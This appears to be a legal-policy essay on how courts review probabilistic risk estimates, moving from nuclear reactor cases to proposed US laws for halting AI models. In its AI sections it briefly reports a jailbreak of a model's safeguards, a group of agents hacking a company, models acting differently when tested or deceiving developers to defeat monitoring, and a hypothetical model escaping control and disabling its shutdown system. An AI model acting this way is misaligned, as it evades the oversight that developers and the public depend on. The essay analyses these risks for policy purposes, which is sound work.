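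Few outsiders could check a full PRA. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland runs to more than 10,000 pages and covers about 22,000 basic failures and errors. A court that reviews such a study on the agency's record sees a summary, and so do most objectors. Since Fukushima, Japan has required operators to carry out and disclose a PRA every five years, according to Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues. The models are still complex, but disclosure at least lets an opposing expert look for the key assumptions.

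John Downer and M. V. Ramana made a more basic objection in *Empires Built on Sand* (2021). They argued that nobody can establish the extremely low failure rates claimed for reactors, because tests cannot reproduce every real condition and nobody can prove that a model includes every way a reactor can fail. Airliners also need very low failure rates, but manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from enormous numbers of flights. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide comparable experience.

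Estimates for newer designs are now too low to check against operating experience. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, an article from an antinuclear group, cites Ramana's criticism of Westinghouse's estimate for its AP1000 reactor, roughly one core melt in two million reactor-years. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would require about six million reactor-years without a melt, which 400 reactors would take 15,000 years to accumulate.

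Practitioners reply that critics are comparing PRAs with the wrong record. Many PRAs cover only accidents that begin inside the plant, or only a reactor running normally, so their totals were not meant to include a tsunami. Plants also improve after each accident, so a worldwide average since the 1970s overstates today's risk. In 2013 NRC Commissioner George Apostolakis started a project to answer those who said after Fukushima that PRA estimates were far below the historical accident rate, and the NRC published the results in 2016. Apostolakis thought the comparison with past accidents was oversimplified, and that people who faulted PRAs for not predicting Fukushima misunderstood what the models were for.

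The point about scope is correct, but it also supports the critics. If a PRA leaves out earthquakes and floods, its total is not the full chance of a core melt, and an agency that presents it as such misleads the court. A licensing decision needs to account for the whole risk, including the parts that analysts find hard to model.

The practitioners' argument is stronger when they defend PRA as a way to find weak points. An operator cannot use accident statistics to decide which valve to replace. At the Beznau plant in Switzerland, the estimated core damage frequency dropped sharply around 1990 after the owner spent half a billion dollars on protected safety systems. The operator could use a PRA to see how much the work had helped. Even Lochbaum opened his report with a 1983 remark by Robert Bernero of the NRC, who thought the industry had concentrated on using PRA to meet safety goals and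 neglected its use in managing risk, which had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

This agreement between critics and practitioners matters for judicial review. Judges have good reason to defer when an agency uses a PRA to choose between two pumps, because such comparisons are what PRAs are most reliable for. But an agency that uses the total risk estimate to declare an accident too remote to study is relying on the least dependable number in the analysis. The same caution applies when an agency compares the cost of a filtered vent with the deaths it would prevent, because that also requires a total.

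### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A calculated probability also depends on the calculation being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very unlikely catastrophes this condition can matter more than the calculated number. The overall probability has two parts:

P(accident) = P(accident, if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

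Suppose an agency estimates a risk at one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a serious flaw undermines the analysis, and in that case the true risk would be 1 in 100. Then

1/1,000,000 × 999/1,000 + 1/100 × 1/1,000 = about 11 in a million.

Of the overall risk of 11 in a million, 10 in a million comes from the possibility of a mistake in the original calculation. Making that calculation more precise would hardly help, because even a result of zero would leave the other 10 in a million.

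A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as the best-known ones. They also examined a safety argument for an American particle collider that took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 3 in 1,000. Two other researchers found a significant gap in the collider's safety case after it had been running for five years.

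A flawed analysis is as likely to overstate a risk as to understate it when the estimate is middling, but if the official figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. No analysis is certain to be sound, but Ord and colleagues argued that this does not mean everything must be forbidden. They said that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the reasoning is wrong, and that harmless acts such as dropping a pencil have no plausible way of causing a disaster.

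For reactors, the same assumptions about error raise low estimates proportionally more than high ones. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would rise only to 1.1 in 10,000, while the AP1000's 1 in 2 million would rise to about 1 in 95,000. Carolina Power & Light's estimate for a fuel fire at Shearon Harris, 3 in 100 million, would rise more than 300-fold.

The figure of 1 in 100 is the weak point because it is only an illustration. For core melts, reactor experience can supply a better one. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a new plant's PRA is flawed, and that a flaw would mean the plant is no safer than the worldwide average of about 1 in 6,000. An estimate of 1 in 2 million then becomes about 1 in 58,000. The plant would still be safe by the NRC's benchmark, but 34 times more dangerous than its designer claims. A technology with no operating record has no comparable average to limit the guess.

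*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applied this reasoning to courts. It noted that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, had spoken of probabilities below 1 in 10 to the 40th power. A judge cannot check the physics behind such a number but can see that the chance of a human mistake is far larger. A judge can more usefully ask how the agency tried to find its own errors. Ord and colleagues recommended independent replication, a second team assigned to argue that the danger is real, and a check of the model against smaller and more common failures. Precursor studies provide that check, and a hearing with opposing experts can serve a purpose similar to the second team's.

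### Fukushima as new evidence

In 2013, two appeals courts considered whether Fukushima required the NRC to revisit its accident estimates. In both cases the agency had already completed its environmental study, and NEPA requires a supplement only if new information gives a seriously different picture of the likely effects.

In *Massachusetts v. NRC*, the state opposed a 20-year renewal for the Pilgrim plant, which had the same general type of reactor and containment as the damaged units at Fukushima. Its expert, Gordon Thompson of the *Orange County* case, counted five core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years, or 1 in 2,900, the same rate that the NRC's 50-50 estimate had implied. On that basis, he thought the estimate for Pilgrim was too low by about a factor of ten. The NRC refused to reopen the hearing because the state had not shown that the Fukushima accident would change the results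 for Pilgrim. The First Circuit upheld the refusal in February, adding that the NRC could still use its ordinary safety powers to apply any lessons from Fukushima to Pilgrim.

The court had good reason to doubt that a worldwide average could displace a study of one plant. Fukushima also accounted for only part of the gap Thompson identified, so the state could have made most of its argument before 2011. Without Fukushima, two meltdowns in the same period would have given a rate of 1 in 7,250. Fukushima raised the observed rate by a factor of 2.5 if each reactor counts, or 1.5 if the site counts once. The state could have argued more persuasively that Fukushima exposed a kind of accident Pilgrim's analysis might have missed, in which one outside event disables several reactors and their backups. That argument would have required evidence about storms and floods at Plymouth, where the plant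 stood.

*Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. NRC* concerned two new AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The objectors relied on a report by an NRC task force that had recommended safety improvements after Fukushima. In May 2013 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency, because the environmental study had already considered severe accidents and the objectors had not explained how the task force's findings would change its conclusions about Vogtle. The court reasoned that a recommendation for better equipment did not amount to a finding that the environmental harm would be greater.

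The NRC did treat the accident as a safety matter. In 2012 it ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, install better instruments in their fuel pools and, if they had containments like Pilgrim's, fit sturdier vents. Becker had treated the NRC's spending on severe accidents as a sign that it took the risk seriously, and these orders support a similar inference. But they also reduced the risk that the objectors wanted the agency to recalculate.

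Both rulings required objectors to show specifically how an accident elsewhere changed the estimate for one plant. This is fair when the plant's PRA is available and the objector can afford an expert. It is harder to justify when the new evidence casts doubt on the method, because a flaw common to many PRAs is not unique to Pilgrim or Vogtle. The NRC could have answered that kind of challenge with a generic study of how much Fukushima should change its accident estimates, and courts could then have reviewed that study once for all plants.

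## How courts could review estimates of AI catastrophe

A judge who doubts an official meltdown estimate can compare it with the record of five melted cores in about 18,000 reactor-years. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Yet the US government began restricting AI models in June 2026 because of the harm they might do, and two proposals in Washington would bring such decisions before a judge. No American court appears to have ruled on an official probability of AI catastrophe, so applying the nuclear rulings to such an estimate is inference, except where a scholar or critic has already made the argument.

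### Export controls and an unpublished framework

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to require US approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the laws unprecedented. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Amazon had told officials about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that could expose its hacking abilities, and that Anthropic got 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government's decision rested on no formal test or agreed threshold for danger.

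A court would probably never have considered that objection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, and so from arbitrary-and-capricious review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers. A Chinese textile company made the second argument in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it because it could not show that the Commerce Department had crossed a clear statutory limit. In *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass" because they rarely succeed.

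The administration also has a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models before release, under Executive Order 14409. Just Security pointed out that the order cites no statute that would support compulsory licensing, and expected courts to block any attempt to impose it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the government had still not published the framework by mid-October. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. A court can't review an estimate that nobody outside the government has seen, and a developer that agrees to hold back a model has no order to challenge.

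In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The label concerned whether the government could rely on a supplier, so she did not have to consider the odds of a disaster.

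### Two proposals for stopping a model

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a large model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition sets no minimum probability, but it requires a present or impending risk, foreseeable and material, that the model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

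The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination for up to 45 days, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose again.

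Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on October 16. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court to block a model and prove its case there. The draft covers risks from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators, as Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The halt would last 45 days, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

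| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Court's review | Deferential, and only after a final order | Independent, before any order |
| Length of the halt | 45 days, then 90, renewable | 45 days |

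Congress has passed neither. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that AI legislation could start moving when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of its draft, and its head of federal affairs said the text did not include everything the company wanted (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

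Under both proposals, a developer challenging an order to stop its model would argue that the official risk estimate is too high, whereas someone challenging a reactor license normally argues that the estimate is too low. Neither proposal appears to let members of the public sue Commerce for failing to act, and courts rarely review an agency's refusal to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a related complaint about the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers make the initial judgment about whether a dangerous model's benefits justify releasing it.

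### Where the estimates come from

The best-known figures come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Those asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median answer of 5 percent. Those asked about the chance of this happening because humans failed to control AI gave a median of 10 percent. A catastrophe caused by failure to control AI can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, so either the wording influenced the answers or the groups differed by chance.

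These figures also estimate a different risk from the one in the bills. If the chance of extinction over a century were 5 percent and spread evenly, the chance in any 90 days would be about 1 in 8,000 for all the world's AI systems combined. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, and an incident that killed 51 people would be far more likely than extinction. Such a survey therefore gives Commerce almost no help in deciding whether one model is an imminent danger.

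Forecasting tournaments make people defend their estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, debate long-term risks for months. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This is a reason for caution about both groups, but it doesn't show whose extinction estimate is more accurate.

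Developers also assess their own models. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the work of the people using them, and described the resulting risk of catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". That wording could describe a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. At Limerick, the NRC relied partly on an estimate by the plant's owner that NRC staff had not verified. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid reliance on self-assessment by having the government license independent organizations to assess the largest developers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects these evaluators to compete to offer the least demanding audits.

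Several researchers have tried to adapt PRA to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a catalogue of a model's abilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the parts of society it could affect. For each hazard, the assessors trace the steps by which it could cause harm, place its likelihood and severity in bands, and record their reasons. Malcolm Murray and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), split an attack into steps and estimate how much AI would help with each. Small changes compound across the steps. If an attack has three steps and AI doubles the chance of success at each, the attack becomes eight times as likely to succeed.

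### How these differ from a reactor assessment

A reactor has a fixed set of pipes, pumps and valves, so engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. Even then, WASH-1400 started from about 130,000 accident sequences. A general-purpose AI model can write software, advise a chemist or run a company's accounts, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. A catalogue like Wisakanto's makes an assessor less likely to forget a whole class of danger, but nobody can show that it is complete.

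Data on AI failures are growing but hard to use. In 2026, a group of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The paper also cites a report that developers and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that evaluators would consider problematic. These incidents resemble the NRC's precursors, but nobody has an accepted way to estimate how close each one came to a catastrophe. If 20,000 incidents each had a 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.02; at 1 in 1 billion, it would be 0.00002. Developers also replace their leading models within months, so one model's record may be of little use in estimating the risk from the next.

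Safeguards may not fail independently either. Suppose a developer has a second model check the first, and each misses 1 dangerous request in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 in 400. If the checker is a copy of the first model, it may make nearly all the same mistakes, and the pair could miss close to 1 in 20. The two generators that share a fuel tank can fail together in the same way. All copies of a model have the same learned parameters, so one flaw can also appear in every copy.

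The biggest difference between AI failures and equipment failures, such as a broken pump, is deliberate action. An attacker can keep rephrasing a forbidden request until a model answers it. If each jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, someone who automates 20,000 attempts has an 86 percent chance of success. Reactor analysts can also usually assume that equipment behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency if the conditions match, but a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The FRONTIER Act accounts for this by counting some cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring as safety incidents.

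In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. This is correct, and it also applies to reactors. The risk at Beznau fell after the owner paid for new safety systems. Whoever makes an estimate can account for this by stating which safeguards it assumes, and a court could then check whether the developer has them.

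### Whether *Baltimore Gas* would apply

The government would probably defend an AI estimate by quoting *Baltimore Gas* on deference to predictions "at the frontiers of science", since few predictions fit that description better. But the facts that made deference easy in 1983 would mostly be missing. A developer would dispute the central finding of an order against its model, whereas NRDC had not disputed the NRC's prediction about waste burial. An emergency order would also depend on the risk finding alone, without the cautious estimates elsewhere in the NRC's table that could offset an error.

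The NRC had also published its reasons after years of studies and hearings. No comparable public record supported the June export controls. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, criticized the lack of a reasoned and transparent process. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would be better explained, because the secretary would have to state the facts and reasons in writing. The secretary would also have to include a technical assessment, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". A department that never published its methods could skip the assessment, leaving a court with less to examine when the methods were least developed.

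Another difficulty is expertise, since courts defer to the NRC partly because it has regulated reactors for half a century. The bill would create an under secretary for AI security, but the commerce secretary could issue an order without that official's agreement. A judge would have good reason to look harder at an order that the department's specialists had opposed.

NEPA supported most of the rulings that made the NRC weigh unlikely harms, but it would be of little use here. It applies to federal actions that affect the physical environment, and a private company doesn't need a federal license to release a model. Someone who wanted Commerce to consider an improbable disaster would have to rely on the new FRONTIER Act or on the Administrative Procedure Act's general requirement that agencies address important aspects of the problem. The FRONTIER Act helps in one place, its standard for adequate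 safeguards, which takes into account the "probability and magnitude" of a model's benefits and catastrophic risks. Judge Sentelle demanded something close to this from the NRC in 2012.

### Deference to a high estimate

In the nuclear cases, deference usually helped the side that wanted to build, but in principle it favors neither side. A court that accepts any reasoned estimate at the frontiers of science must accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as readily as a 1 in 10,000 chance. Vermeule's theory leads to the same result, since he argues that an official can rationally assume the worst but does not have to.

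People who want strict AI regulation might therefore welcome judicial deference, and developers might fear it. Events in 2026 give developers some reason for that fear. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the administration had singled out Anthropic after the company refused to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. An official who wanted to punish a company could choose the most alarming estimate available, and a deferential court might not notice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes tying limits on AI development to assessed risk, but acknowledges that such a scheme is more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence because risk assessment is subjective.

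Anthropic's draft would remove that danger by ending deference, but judges might then have to choose between the experts' estimates, which McMillan avoided doing in Charlotte. They would also have to decide quickly, using partly secret evidence and without technical members like those on an NRC licensing board.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also objected, Hashim reported, that the draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic could answer that a court would reach this question only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would already have taken the danger into account. But that finding establishes only that the danger exceeds a minimum. A risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 6 million would both meet it, and the court should weigh them very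 differently against the same lost revenue.

Under either proposal, a court could test for bias by checking whether Commerce used the same method for other developers' models. If Commerce averaged the experts' estimates for one company and used the highest estimate for another, it would have to explain the difference, even if each method was defensible on its own.

### The Benzene decision and significant risk

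The Supreme Court once told an agency that it must establish a risk before regulating it. The case concerned benzene, which causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no level was known to be safe. It did not estimate how many workers the change would save.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision, the Supreme Court voted five to four to set aside a limit on workers' exposure to benzene issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, read the statute to require OSHA to show that existing exposures more likely than not posed a significant risk. He thought a 1 in 1 billion chance of death was plainly insignificant,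 but a reasonable person might well consider 1 in 1,000 significant. OSHA did not have to be certain, and it could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the plurality would leave workers unprotected whenever science could not yet measure the danger.

The decision interpreted a workplace safety statute, so it would not bind a court reading an AI law. But a litigant could make a similar argument about the FRONTIER Act's requirement of a "material" risk. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what "material" and "imminent" mean, unless Congress left that to Commerce. They would still defer to Commerce on how large the risk is. For example, they could hold that a risk of 1 in 1 million is not material and then accept the secretary's finding that the risk is 1 in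 1,000.

A court that used Stevens's 1 in 1,000 as a fixed limit would repeat the mistake the AEC made with its Class Nine label, ignoring how much harm an accident would do. Stevens was discussing the chance that one exposed person would die, but an AI incident could kill 60 people or 1 million. Commerce should have to show a lower probability when the harm would be greater, and Congress could write this into the definition.

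The Benzene decision also distinguishes the size of a risk from the government's confidence in it, and parties to AI disputes could easily confuse the two. If an official were 60 percent confident that the chance of a catastrophe was at least 1 in 1,000, that finding would meet Stevens's standard, even though a catastrophe would remain very unlikely.

### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose Commerce asks three equally qualified experts for the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year, and they answer 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The ordinary, or arithmetic, average is

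(0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.0367, or 3.7 percent.

The geometric average multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root:

∛(0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.0046, or 0.46 percent.

The arithmetic average is eight times the geometric one, and the median, 1 percent, lies between them. If Commerce barred the release of models with a risk above 2 percent, the same expert estimates would lead it to block this model if it used the arithmetic average and allow it if it used the geometric average.

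The geometric average is more sensitive to very low estimates, and the arithmetic average to very high ones. If the lowest expert says 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic average stays at 3.7 percent but the geometric average drops to 0.1 percent. If the highest expert says 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 10, the arithmetic average rises to 17 percent and the geometric average to only 0.8 percent. An agency could get the answer it wanted by choosing the formula or adding one expert with an extreme view.

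Which average is right depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three has the correct theory and nobody knows which, the arithmetic average is the overall probability, for the same reason that Ord and colleagues added the risk from a sound analysis to the risk from a flawed one. If all three are roughly estimating the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric average is a better guess. Some forecasting researchers favor the geometric average of the odds, rather than of the probabilities, because it has often performed well on questions with known answers, though those questions rarely involved events as unlikely as a catastrophe.

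Nuclear regulators have dealt with conflicting expert estimates of earthquake hazards. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked panels of experts to estimate these hazards at plants in the eastern United States. Its average results were much higher than those of an industry study, largely because of one of its five experts on ground shaking. The two studies' medians were closer, and the NRC used medians in its 1997 guidance on earthquake design. Meanwhile, a committee of specialists recommended that such studies have experts explain their reasoning and challenge each other's before anyone combined their estimates.

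Under *State Farm*, a court could require Commerce to say which average it used and why, and to show whether another would change the decision. The court would not have to pick the correct average itself. If the experts' figures all fell on the same side of the limit, the choice of average wouldn't change the decision. In the example they don't, so a judge who accepted 3.7 percent without an explanation would be deferring to a formula that nobody had defended. Publishing the three original estimates would take almost no effort.

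### Plans for a model that has escaped

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they would identify and respond to a serious safety incident. Such a plan raises the question of whether to use joint or conditional probability, on which Judges Bork and Wald disagreed in the Diablo Canyon case.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of escaping its developer's control, and an escaped model has a 1 in 5 chance of disabling its shutdown system. The chance of both is 1 in 50,000 a year. A developer might call that too remote to justify a separate shutdown system. On Wald's reasoning, the relevant figure is the 1 in 5 chance that the main system fails after an escape.

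The two failures are also unlikely to be independent. A model that can break out of a secured network may be able to interfere with the monitoring software on the same network. A court reviewing a rule on emergency plans could ask whether the agency had considered this, even if the court did not know how likely an escape was.

### Attacks of unknown frequency

Nobody knows how often someone will try to use an AI model to make a biological weapon. The Ninth Circuit required a study of attacks on nuclear sites even without an estimate of their probability. That approach suits AI better than the Third Circuit's, because evaluators can test how much a model would help an attacker without estimating how many attackers there are.

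Developers already reason this way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes an "inability" argument for releasing a model, that is, an argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it. This resembles the NRC's study of the Diablo Canyon casks, which assumed a successful attack and found that the radiation dose would be small. The inability argument fails once a model is capable enough to do serious harm. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold, which again depends on the number and skill of the attackers.

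Commerce could still calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify an order. If a 90-day halt costs $500 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion, it is worthwhile on average if the chance of that catastrophe in those 90 days would otherwise be above 0.5 percent. If three experts put this chance at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, two of them would support the halt. A judge can follow this comparison and ask the developer which figures it disputes. But the comparison also requires an estimate of the damage, which for the worst outcomes may be as uncertain as the probability.

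### One finding for many models

O'Connor accepted a generic finding for nuclear waste, while Becker rejected one for severe accidents, which vary from plant to plant. AI raises both kinds of question. Commerce could settle by rule how to test whether a model can help with a bioweapon, because that question is common to all models. Whether a particular model's safeguards are adequate depends on the model, who can use it, and whether the developer has released its parameters for anyone to download.

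The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Anthropic's draft sets the threshold at 10²⁵. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that computing power is "a screen, not a definition of risk", because better algorithms and later training can make a smaller model just as dangerous. A court should easily uphold such a threshold for deciding which models to examine, but it would be much weaker as proof that a model above it is dangerous or that one below it is safe.

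An emergency order under the bill would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading the order by making a small change. But the order would also cover, without a separate finding, a later model that might have better safeguards or lack the dangerous ability. The bill lets the developer ask the secretary to lift the order in part, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. As with the NRC's waivers, how readily a court accepts the general finding should depend on whether the department takes these requests seriously.

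### The case against the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. They said a credible forecast needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that forecasts of human extinction caused by AI have neither. On their view, a court reviewing such a probability would be reviewing a guess, even though it is expressed as a number. Leonie Koessler and colleagues took a more moderate position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They thought developers should use risk estimates to help set limits on what a model can do, and then rely mainly on those limits, because abilities are easier to measure than risks.

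Their doubts are well founded for extinction, but less so for a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, which has closer precedents. The nuclear rulings are still relevant because several concerned numbers that nobody could verify, yet the judges found clear faults, such as a missing analysis of consequences or a finding the agency had never made. A court can identify the same faults in a decision about AI without believing any of the probabilities.

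A more practical objection is that court review may be too slow. The Skull Valley license took more than eight years, while Anthropic's models were back in use after 19 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might wait 45 days for a final order before it could challenge the evidence in court, and the order would expire 90 days later. A full trial of the experts' estimates would not fit into that time, but a short hearing on one disputed assumption might. McMillan took only four days, and the bill requires the court to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit. Courts can also decide a dispute after an order expires if the dispute is likely to recur.

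A reactor license also concerns one plant, whereas blocking one AI model may leave similar ones in use. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If five equally dangerous models are available, stopping one may reduce the total risk by much less than a fifth, because attackers can switch to the others. Commerce should therefore estimate both how dangerous the model is and how much an order would reduce the danger. Breyer made a related point about reactors and coal. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defenses against other AI, so blocking a model could also remove a defense.

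Mistakes about AI may be harder to undo than mistakes about reactors. The NRC can shut down a reactor, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. That favors a cautious estimate before such a release, since a wrongful halt would only delay it. But the government may have less power over these releases than over reactors. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concluded that recent Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path for regulating downloadable models.

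The First Amendment could also change the standard of review. Running a reactor is not protected speech, but courts have not settled whether a model's parameters are. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argued that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not parameters count as speech. When the government licenses speech in advance, courts have traditionally required it to go to a judge promptly and carry the burden of proof. If that rule applied to AI models, a court could not defer to Commerce's estimate as it defers to the NRC's. Anthropic's draft would then be closer than the FRONTIER Act to what the Constitution requires.
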